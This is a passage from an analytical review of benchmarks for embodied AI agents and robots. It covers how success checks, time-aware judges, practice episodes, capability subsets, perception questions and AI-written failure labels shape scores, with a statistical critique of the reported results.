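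The plug result is the most instructive because RoboDojo's precise tasks, which include plugging in a charger, gained more from the extra steps than any other group. In simulation, the arm can bump into a socket repeatedly, but on a real arm, a hard contact can trigger a protective stop, which usually ends the trial. With only 11 trials, though, an agent that succeeded 20% of the time would still fail every trial in about 9% of such tests.

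Human help also made a difference on the real robots. With a pair of five-fingered hands, Astra failed all three attempts to grasp an object. When people supplied ready-made grasp scripts, the same model on the same robot succeeded in all three attempts.

### Checks on the state of the world

The success check is also part of the test conditions. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* uses a bacon-cooking task from Behavior-1K to show how this check can go wrong. The goal is a list of conditions on the objects in the kitchen, and the central one is that all the bacon is "cooked". The simulator checks the conditions at every step, and the episode succeeds the first time they all hold.

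In this simulator, bacon permanently counts as cooked once its temperature passes a threshold, even if it later burns. The goal also does not require the agent to turn off the stove.

A check can also be too strict. One Bench2Dex task is to put three condiments into a box. An agent that lays the soy sauce or the vinegar on its side fails, although the instruction doesn't rule this out.

In one run in the team's simulated flat, Astra opened the refrigerator to put the milk away, then started carrying fruit to the table. The door stayed open for nearly eight minutes, from 300 to 765 seconds into the episode. A check on the final state would miss this because the door was closed by the end. In another run, Astra moved a book while tidying a desk, and the robot's arm knocked other items to the floor and pushed the monitor out of place. A check on the book's position would miss this damage.

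The criticism applies to some benchmarks more than others. In the exam, Wang and colleagues require some goals to hold for a set time, so an object about to slip from the gripper doesn't count as success. Some of their tasks also have rules for the whole episode. In one, the robot must tip a potato from a tray into a box without touching the potato. Astra got it into the box but failed because a finger had touched the potato once.

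### A judge that follows the whole episode

The flat's designers propose a different kind of judge, which gives more credit for better results. In their example, someone who leaves in 15 minutes asks, "Could you make me breakfast?" Toast earns 0.5, egg and toast earns 0.8, and egg, toast and coffee earns 1.0. Burned food earns nothing.

The credit also depends on when breakfast arrives. If $t$ is the time in minutes, its value is

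$$V(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & t \le 15 \\ (30 - t)/15 & 15 < t < 30 \\ 0 & t \ge 30 \end{cases}$$

The team does not specify how to combine the two numbers, but multiplying them is the simplest way. Egg and toast after ten minutes would then score 0.8. A full breakfast after 24 minutes would score 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.4, because the resident would already have left.

Other rules cover the rest of the home. The agent must close the refrigerator within a minute of opening it, turn off an empty burner within two minutes and dry a wet floor within five. It must never start a fire, and the robot must never touch a person. Under these rules, the judge would have caught the open refrigerator. The team describes all the numbers as illustrative, and the example does not set a penalty for breaking a rule.

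The judge's clock keeps running while the agent thinks and for five minutes after it announces that it has finished. In one run in the flat, Astra was frying an egg and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took eight seconds, and the burner went off about 90 seconds after the egg had set. By then the egg had charred. A simulator that paused for the model would have hidden part of this delay.

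#### Difficulties

The team admits that such a judge would be hard to build. It would need physical facts, such as whether an egg has burned, which simulators still model crudely. Multimodal models are not yet a good substitute for those facts. In one study the team cites, the models judged success on difficult assembly tasks with at most 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. In another, the agent's written reasoning could mislead the model judging it.

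Simulation errors can also distort the score, because the judge cannot separate them from the agent's behaviour. A door hinge with the wrong physics could make a good agent fail. Simulations have predicted real-world results for short tabletop tasks, but nobody has shown this for long household chores.

A running clock also makes scores harder to reproduce, since they depend on hardware speed and how busy the model's provider is. Advancing the clock by a fixed amount per token would solve this, but the clock would no longer reflect the delays of a real system. Episodes that last an hour or more are also expensive to repeat.

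Someone also has to decide that egg and toast are worth 0.8. The team suggests checking the judge against people's rankings of different outcomes, which is sensible but adds work for every new task. Their evidence is a few runs they chose as examples, so it shows what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

### Practice before the scored test

Benchmarks can also let an agent learn on the robot before scoring the agent. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model gets five practice episodes in different scenes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and programs it wrote during practice. The new scenes have different rooms, lighting, layouts and details, such as another melody on a toy piano.

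| Model | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

The score is higher than the number of successes because it includes partial credit. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. Only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine in its finished episodes.

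This kind of practice falls between the exam's single attempt and the demonstrations in the Astra study. It is also more realistic than saved moments, since a real robot's owner could let it practise a chore five times. The new scenes reduce the risk that a model repeats movements that worked during practice.

The success checks differ in how much of the episode they cover. To pass the coffee task, the robot must pour at least 150 ml of water through the filter and spill no more than 5%. The piano task only requires the last key presses to match the melody, so a model could hit several wrong notes first and still pass.

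### Generous conditions as an estimate of the upper limit

One argument for generous conditions is that they show what a model could achieve. Wang and colleagues describe the Privileged score as an approximate upper bound on the Standard score, and the Astra study aimed to find the model's limits. Another argument is that robot models normally train on a benchmark's demonstrations, so withholding these from a general model would make the comparison unfair.

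Astra failed 88 of the exam's 391 tasks in the Privileged setting, which gives it exact positions and unlimited restarts. It solved only four of those 88 (5%) in the Standard setting, where it has cameras and one attempt. If Astra fails a task in the Privileged setting, it will almost certainly fail it in the Standard setting too, so developers can set such tasks aside until the model improves.

Success in the Privileged setting, where the agent gets full help, is much less informative about performance in the Standard setting. Of the 303 tasks that Astra solved in the Privileged setting, it solved 112 (37%) in the Standard one.

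The limit is also less firm for other models. Argon solved 18 tasks in the Standard setting that it had failed in the Privileged one, probably because many of its Privileged attempts ended without an answer. Its Privileged score therefore understates what it could do in a better harness.

Generous conditions also don't reliably show how far apart two models are. Argon scored 42.7% and Kimi 3.1 Pro scored 37.6% in the Privileged setting, but by the exam's main scores, Argon solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi.

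The fairness argument holds for comparing models on one benchmark, where the demonstrations exist, but it is weaker for someone with a new task, who would have no demonstrations to give either kind of model.

An upper limit is therefore worth measuring if researchers also run the same tasks under ordinary conditions, as the exam does. Astra's 100% on LIBERO-Long++ is also an upper limit, because Astra studied demonstrations first and had up to ten times the normal number of steps and almost an hour of computing per episode. The score means little without those details.

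## Ways to measure separate capabilities

Giving GPT-6 Astra exact object positions or unlimited restarts showed which kinds of help it could use. That approach needs a simulator that can supply the help, and hundreds of further episodes. Researchers also use five other methods to measure separate capabilities. Applied to the cold apple slice, they would work like this:

| Method | What researchers would do |
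|---|---|
| Capability subsets | Give the agent the whole chore with a harder instruction, for example one that never uses the word "apple" |
| Separate modules | Describe the kitchen correctly in text and have the model write only the goal conditions, or only the plan |
| Questions without acting | Show the model a picture and ask where to grip the apple |
| Paired simple and composite tasks | Have the agent turn its camera towards an apple, and separately have it do the whole chore |
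| Failure labels | Let the agent attempt the whole chore, then find the step at which it went wrong |

Capability subsets and failure labels assess abilities within whole tasks. The other three methods isolate an ability, but this makes the test less like the work a robot has to do.

### Capability subsets in EmbodiedBench

Yang and colleagues sorted EmbodiedBench's tasks into six subsets. The table describes them and gives two models' percentage success rates on each subset's 50 tasks in EB-Habitat, the environment for moving objects between pieces of furniture.

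| Subset | What the tasks are like | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary tasks of low to medium difficulty | 86 | 96 |
| Common sense | The instruction describes an object by a fact about it, such as a fridge as something that keeps food fresh | 44 | 68 |
| Complex instruction | Longer text, some of it irrelevant, surrounds the request | 56 | 78 |
| Spatial awareness | The instruction identifies objects by their position relative to others | 36 | 38 |
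| Visual appearance | The instruction identifies objects by colour or shape | 68 | 70 |
| Long horizon | The task needs many actions | 64 | 58 |

For the household and manipulation tasks, people wrote instructions and GPT-4o produced variations of them. Yang and colleagues reorganised an existing dataset for EB-Habitat and generated the navigation tasks with a program. The navigation tasks have no spatial subset, and the manipulation tasks have no long-horizon subset.

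Yang and colleagues conclude that long-horizon planning is the hardest of the six, though their tables only partly support this. In EB-Habitat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 96% on the base tasks to 58% on the long ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 82% to 26%. But across seven commercial models and three environments that have a long-horizon subset, the long tasks had the lowest score in 11 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. In EB-Habitat, the four models with the best averages all did worse on spatial awareness than on long tasks.

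A drop on long tasks also may not mean that an agent plans badly, because small chances of error add up over many steps. If, for illustration, base tasks took five steps and long tasks took fifteen, an agent that got 97% of steps right would score 86% and 63%, almost exactly GPT-4o's results.

#### How much chance affects a subset score

A small subset gives an imprecise score. For $n$ tasks and a success rate $p$, the usual 95% margin of error is

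$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score near 50% on 50 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With all 300 tasks in EB-Habitat, the margin is about six points.

GPT-4o scored 64% on the long tasks in EB-Habitat and Claude scored 58%, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-4o plans better over long sequences. That is 32 tasks against 29. For scores in this range on so few tasks, the gap would have to be about 19 percentage points to make chance an unlikely explanation.

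Both models attempted the same tasks, and comparing them task by task is usually more sensitive. That comparison could not establish a difference here, even if GPT-4o had solved every task that Claude solved and three more. If the models were equally capable, all three would favor the same model a quarter of the time by chance. A subset would need roughly 500 tasks to detect a six-point gap reliably.

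Claude's 24-point lead on the common-sense tasks in EB-Habitat is large enough to matter. But EmbodiedBench has 22 subset scores for each model, so two equally good models scoring near 50% would differ by 20 points or more on about one subset by chance. A large gap in a single subset is a reason to test further, and a similar gap in several environments would be much better evidence of a real difference.

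#### Sorting 110 failures

For the sample of GPT-4o's failures described earlier, Yang and colleagues took ten episodes from each of the six household and five manipulation subsets. They matched each error to a part of the model's reply: its description of the image, its reasoning about earlier actions, or its plan.

On household tasks, 55% of the errors were in planning and 41% in reasoning. They included invalid actions (22%) and failures to notice a planning mistake in the record of past actions (17%). On manipulation tasks, 44% of the errors were in planning, mostly wrong estimates of where to put the gripper.

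Taking ten failures from every subset gives each subset the same weight, although GPT-4o failed 27 household tasks with visual descriptions and only 16 with complex instructions. The percentages therefore don't represent its failures as a whole. "Planning" also covers different abilities in the two environments, since skipping a trip to the fridge has little in common with placing a gripper two centimetres too far left.

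### Testing the parts of a planner separately

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) splits the planning of household tasks into four modules and tests language models on each. While a model handles one module, existing data or software supplies the rest, so mistakes in an earlier module don't affect the results for a later one.

| Module | The model receives | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
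| Goal interpretation | The starting state and an instruction in English | The conditions that define success |
| Subgoal decomposition | The starting state and the formal goal | A sequence of intermediate states |
| Action sequencing | The starting state, the formal goal and the rules for each action | A sequence of actions |
| Transition modelling | The starting state, the formal goal and the names of the available actions | When each action is possible and what it changes |

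All four modules use the same formal language. A goal has the form

$$g = a_1 \text{ then } \ldots \text{ then } a_k \text{ then } (p_1 \land \ldots \land p_\ell)$$

where each $a$ is an action that must happen in order and each $p$ is a condition on the final state. The cold apple slice needs no particular actions, only three conditions: the apple is sliced, a slice is cold, and that slice is on the table.

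To score goal interpretation, a program compares the model's list with the correct one. Suppose a model gives the three correct conditions and adds "the fridge is open". Three of its four conditions are correct (a precision of 0.75) and it has found all three correct ones (a recall of 1). The score, called F1, combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 1}{0.75 + 1} \approx 0.86$$

Li and colleagues found that most models make the mistake of treating intermediate steps as part of the goal. For the task "drinking water", for example, some listed an open freezer as part of the goal.

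For action sequencing, a simulator checks whether the plan is possible and reaches the goal. Subgoals can't run in a simulator directly, so a search program first looks for actions that lead from one subgoal to the next. For transition modelling, a program compares the model's rules with the correct ones and checks whether planning software can use them.

Li and colleagues tested 18 language models in two household simulators, BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome. OpenAI's o1-preview led in BEHAVIOR with 74.9% against 64.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was strong at interpreting goals in BEHAVIOR, while Mistral Large did well at sequencing actions in VirtualHome. These models are from 2024 and long outdated.

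Li and colleagues report a 45.2% rate of errors that make a plan impossible to carry out, including 19.5% for missing steps and 14.2% for unnecessary ones. Models omitted steps such as having a seated person stand up first, or opening a closed container before taking something out. Longer plans were less feasible, and plans reached the goal less often when the environment had more kinds of objects and states. Asking for subgoals first did not make planning easier, since a model still had to break the goal into feasible steps.

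This method locates planning errors more precisely than an overall success rate, but the models receive no images. The starting state already lists every object and its condition, which is much of what a real robot has to find out. The separate scores also don't show how the modules work together. For example, a robot that misreads its goal will carry out a good plan for the wrong task.

### Questions about pictures

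In a perception test, the model answers a question about one or more pictures without having to act, and a program compares the answer with the true value. *Embodied3DBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has about 21,000 questions on simulated tabletop scenes.

There are six kinds of question. Three concern the layout of the scene:

- Grounding: mark an object or a part of one, such as the silver handle of a pot.
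- Spatial relation: say whether the book is to the left or right of the toy, or how many metres apart two objects are.
- Correspondence: find a point from one picture in a second picture taken from another angle.

The other three concern handling objects:

- Affordance: show where to pull a drawer and in which direction.
- Trajectory: give the path the gripper should follow.
- Grasp point: show where to grip a toy bus.

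Most questions have two versions, one that uses positions in the picture and one that uses positions in three-dimensional space. The table gives scores out of 100 for the three-dimensional version. The second-to-last column is for an open-weight model that Zhang and colleagues trained on 1.3 million similar questions.

| Kind of question | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
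| Grounding | 31.7 | 21.0 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Correspondence | 29.2 | 42.1 | 68.4 | 66.1 |
| Spatial relation | 77.7 | 65.2 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| Affordance | 53.1 | 28.5 | 72.1 | 42.7 |
| Trajectory | 38.0 | 44.5 | 65.5 | 68.6 |
| Grasp point | 57.0 | 39.4 | 89.3 | 70.2 |

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2025 or earlier and conclude that models understand relations between objects well and that perception for handling objects is the main bottleneck. The scores support the first conclusion better than the second. Every model did better on spatial relations than on any other three-dimensional question, but every model did worse on grounding, a layout question, than on grasp points.

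The scores for different questions aren't on a common scale either. Zhang and colleagues convert a distance error $x$ into a score of $100e^{-\alpha x}$, with $\alpha$ set separately for each task. An error of five centimetres scores 61 if $\alpha$ is 10 and 78 if it is 5. A low score can therefore come from poor models or a strict scale.

Human scores are a better reference point. GPT-5 trailed people by 37 points on correspondence, 31 on trajectories and 13 on grasps, but beat them on spatial relations and affordance. By this measure, it was weakest at combining two views and planning a path, which belong to different groups of questions.

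Even the good scores on spatial relations hide differences on specific types of question. On direction questions, GPT-5 got 88.7% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42.9%. Guessing would get 50% if all these questions offer two options, as the published example does.

#### Whether good answers predict good actions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the question scores matter for robots. They took a robot-control model, replaced the part that processes images and text with either InternVL3.5-8B or Qwen3-VL-4B, and trained both versions on LIBERO's manipulation tasks. The version with Qwen learned faster and ended with a higher success rate. Qwen had also done better on the questions, with a three-dimensional average of 40.1 against InternVL's 25.2.

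This is consistent with the questions measuring something useful, but two models are too few to show a relationship. These two also come from different developers and differ in much more than their perception scores. A stronger test would compare the Qwen model before and after its training on the questions, which raised its average score from 40.1 to 72.5. If the questions capture what a robot needs, the trained version should also control a robot better. Zhang and colleagues leave training robot models on their questions to future work.

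The answer key for some questions is also too narrow. The correct grasp point is the simulated gripper's position when it closed, but most objects can be gripped in several places, so a model could lose points for a good grasp. The trained model's score of 89.3, compared with 70.2 for people, may partly reflect learning which grasps the simulator tends to use.

### Simple and composite tasks in the same rooms

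*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* introduces NativeEmbodied, a benchmark that comes closer to testing whether an isolated skill matters for a whole task. It places simple and composite tasks, 1,085 in all, in the same simulated homes.

The four simple tasks each target one skill:

- Perception: list the objects in view, where each one is relative to the agent and what it stands on.
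- Alignment: turn the camera until a visible object is at the centre of the picture.
- Navigation: get within one metre of an object that is visible from the start.
- Planning: carry out a chore using ready-made commands for moving around.

The three composite tasks combine these skills. In exploration, the agent answers a question about the home, such as how many ladles are in the room. In search, it must find an object, approach it and centre it in the picture. In interaction, it must put an object in a given place. In every task except planning, the agent chooses how far to move and turn each time.

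The study tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier. These are the success rates of six of them, in per cent, except that perception is an F1 score:

| Model | Perception | Alignment | Navigation | Planning | Search | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.0 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 72.5 | 34.6 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 74.9 | 45.1 | 35.4 | 66.3 | 17.6 | 26.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 45.1 | 41.7 | 68.4 | 14.4 | 33.7 |
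| Claude 4 Opus | 79.6 | 39.3 | 53.5 | 67.9 | 4.6 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 58.6 | 0.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.4 | 12.7 | 61.1 | 37.8 | 2.0 | 8.3 |

(The paper's text names GPT-4o as the only model above 50% on alignment, but in its table that model is o3.)

The models had similar perception scores but very different alignment scores. GPT-4o could name most objects in a picture but could rarely turn the camera to face one. Across all 15 models, alignment has a correlation of 0.83 with search (0.73 without o3, which is far ahead on both), compared with 0.39 for navigation, so alignment scores better predict which models can find objects.

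Scores on the simple tasks don't fully explain scores on the composite ones. If search required only navigation and alignment, and these succeeded independently, o3 would succeed in about 41% of searches and Claude 4 Opus in 21%. They actually succeed in 35% and 5%. Search also requires an agent to decide where to look, which neither simple task tests because the object is in view from the start. Claude 4 Opus may be much worse than o3 at this.

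#### Supplying one skill at a time

The study's best evidence comes from rerunning the composite tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each time replacing one skill with a perfect substitute. The substitutes were a text description of everything in view, a command that aims the camera at a visible object, a command that moves the agent straight to a visible object, and a ready-made list of subtasks.

The text description made little difference. Help with planning and help with navigation each improved exploration and interaction. In search, aiming the camera helped most, moving to the object helped somewhat, and the list of subtasks did little. These results agree with the correlations and are stronger evidence because the researchers changed only one thing at a time.

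The study's conclusion that current models see well enough goes too far, since the experiment used one model and the alignment task itself tests a kind of perception. To centre an object, a model has to judge how far the object is from the middle of the picture and convert that into an angle. Naming the object does not help with this. GPT-5 had a similar problem in Embodied3DBench, where errors in three-dimensional coordinates made up 28.6% of its mistakes.

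In a second experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus did better on perception and planning but worse on alignment and navigation when they reasoned before each action. An average score would not show these opposite effects.

Scores for different skills are not directly comparable here either. The researchers had a strong model try each task five times, then removed tasks that proved impossible or too easy. Success rates of 70% on planning and 40% on alignment therefore depend partly on which tasks remained. Comparing models on the same skill avoids this problem.

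### Labelling the stage of failure

Wang and colleagues kept the full tasks of the Embodied First Exam and labelled each failure afterwards. They split 427 of the 456 scored tasks into stages, where a stage is a change in the world that a person would mention when explaining the task. A task in which the robot stores a tomato in a fridge, for instance, has three such changes: the door opens, the tomato goes in and the door shuts. Tasks have 5.6 stages on average, and a graph shows which stages must come before others.

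Each failed attempt gets at most one failure stage. This is the stage where something irreversible happened, such as a fall, or otherwise the stage with the earliest mistake that the agent never corrected. For example, when Claude Opus 5.5 put a tomato into a fridge and then fell while carrying the milk, the attempt was labeled as failing at the milk stage, with "loss of balance" as the visible cause.

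#### What the labels show

The three strongest agents tended to fail at the same stage of a task (56% of the time, against 31% by chance). The chance figure accounts for agents failing early more often than late. But in the Standard setting, where the agent gets only sensor readings and usually a single attempt, two agents that failed at the same stage showed the same visible problem only 40% of the time. The clustering is therefore better evidence of which steps are hard than of why a particular agent fails.

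The most common failure stage for a task also tended to be the same in the Privileged setting, where the agent has full information and unlimited restarts. The two settings had the same most common failure stage in 57% of tasks, compared with 9% expected by chance, after excluding tasks where it was the first stage in both.

Once an agent reaches a stage, how often it fails there depends strongly on how much precision the stage requires. Wang and colleagues call a stage precise if it needs a tight fit, an exact pose or path, or contact with a moving object. A coarse stage only requires something less exact, such as reaching an area or getting an object into a container. The table gives failure rates (%) for all eight agents combined.

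| Stage | Privileged | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling parts | 34 | 80 |
| Catching | 18 | 57 |
| Striking an object | 11 | 55 |
| Placing an object | 23 | 35 |
| Closing a door or lid | 5 | 9 |
| All precise stages | 22 | 56 |
| All coarse stages | 22 | 38 |

Agents failed equally often at precise and coarse stages in the Privileged setting, but more often at precise stages in the Standard setting. Part of this difference arises because different attempts reach these stages in the two settings. Among stages that the same agent reached on the same task in both settings, the failure rate was 25 percentage points higher in the Standard setting for precise stages and 15 points higher for coarse ones, so the gap is smaller but remains.

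Counting failures per stage reached instead of per failed attempt can reverse a conclusion about how well an agent holds objects. GPT-6 Astra lost its hold on an object in 17.4% of its failed attempts, the largest share of any agent, but it also reached more stages that require holding one. It lost its hold at 5.6% of those stages, compared with 7.5% for the other seven agents combined, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

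The same method clearly separates weak agents from strong ones. At stages where the robot has to touch something, the five weaker agents failed without making contact 9.1% to 18.5% of the time, compared with 2.7% to 3.7% for the three strongest.

#### Labels written by AI

GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the graphs and most of the failure labels, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the other labels and reviewed them all. People checked earlier versions and added the mistakes they found to the instructions as worked examples, then the models wrote all the labels again. The models labeled 6,779 attempts, far more than a research team could easily label by hand.

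GPT-6.1 Sol may favour GPT-6 Astra when labelling, since both belong to the same family. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 may also label differently. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled every attempt by Kimi 3.1 Pro, and 49% of Kimi's failures were given no root cause, compared with 8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Wang and colleagues warn readers not to compare agents on root causes.

The larger problem is that the labels come from videos and logs, in which a wrong estimate of an object's position can look the same as a clumsy movement. Only 4% of failures in the Standard setting are labelled as perception errors, and 47% of all analysed failures have no label more specific than "control". But Astra did considerably better when given exact object positions, so perception errors probably cause many more failures than are labelled that way.

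The stage at which an attempt fails is easier to see on video than the cause, so the AI's stage labels deserve more trust than its cause labels. People could measure how reliable the labels are by labelling a random sample of the final attempts themselves and counting how often they agree with the AI.

### Sorting benchmarks by capability

Other researchers sort existing tests by the capabilities they measure instead of building new ones. *Embodied Arena* (2025) describes a platform used to test more than 30 models on 22 benchmarks for question answering, navigation and planning. It defines seven capabilities: object perception, spatial perception, temporal perception, knowledge of the physical world, reasoning, navigation and task planning. These are divided into 25 finer dimensions, such as counting objects, judging distances or planning with a time constraint.

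The platform ranks models by benchmark and by capability. Ranking models within one capability is sounder than comparing one model's scores across capabilities, since all the models answer the same questions. But the list of capabilities doesn't include carrying out a grasp. The closest is predicting how someone could handle an object, which is also tested with questions about pictures.

In the survey of 64 benchmarks mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues used five functions and a stricter rule. They counted a benchmark as measuring a function only if it scores that function directly, not just if an agent needs it to succeed. The table shows the 41 benchmarks for robots and embodied agents separately from the full set, which also covers agents that use computers, answer questions or generate videos.

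| Function | Scored directly, all 64 | Scored directly, 41 embodied |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | 55 | 39 |
| Perceiving | 27 | 17 |
| Planning | 7 | 7 |
| Predicting the effects of actions | 5 | 2 |
| Checking the outcome | 3 | 2 |

Sorting benchmarks by ability involves judgement, and the two schemes disagree about VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms. Embodied Arena lists planning among the abilities it measures, while Chen and colleagues count it as a test of perception only.

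#### Predicting effects

The five benchmarks that score prediction all test models that generate a video or another simulated future. Two of the benchmarks, Dream.exe and RoboWM-Bench, check whether a robot could use the prediction. But none of the tested models goes on to compare several possible actions, choose one and update its forecast after seeing the result.

The count slightly overstates the gap, because the survey's 64 benchmarks don't include Embodied Agent Interface. Its transition modelling task tests whether a model can predict what an action changes, although only in formal descriptions. A test for embodied agents could have the agent predict, before each action, where the objects will end up, and compare the prediction with the result in the simulator. This would show whether an agent knocked over a cup because it didn't expect to touch it or because it accepted the risk.

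#### Checking outcomes

RoboCerebra and AgenticLab are the two embodied benchmarks that score an agent's checks of its own work. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how often an agent accepts a failed attempt as a success and how often it rejects a successful one. They also recommend measuring how long an agent takes to notice a failure and whether it recovers. An agent that detects every dropped apple only after the robot has left the kitchen would score well on accuracy but be of little use.

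One run of the exam partly tested this ability by hiding the notice of success from Astra. Astra had to decide for itself when to stop, and it failed if it achieved the outcome and then undid it. Its success rate did not fall, so Astra seems to recognise its own successes well. This may not hold for weaker models. A false belief that the task was done was the labelled cause of 7.6% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures, compared with 0.6% of Astra's.
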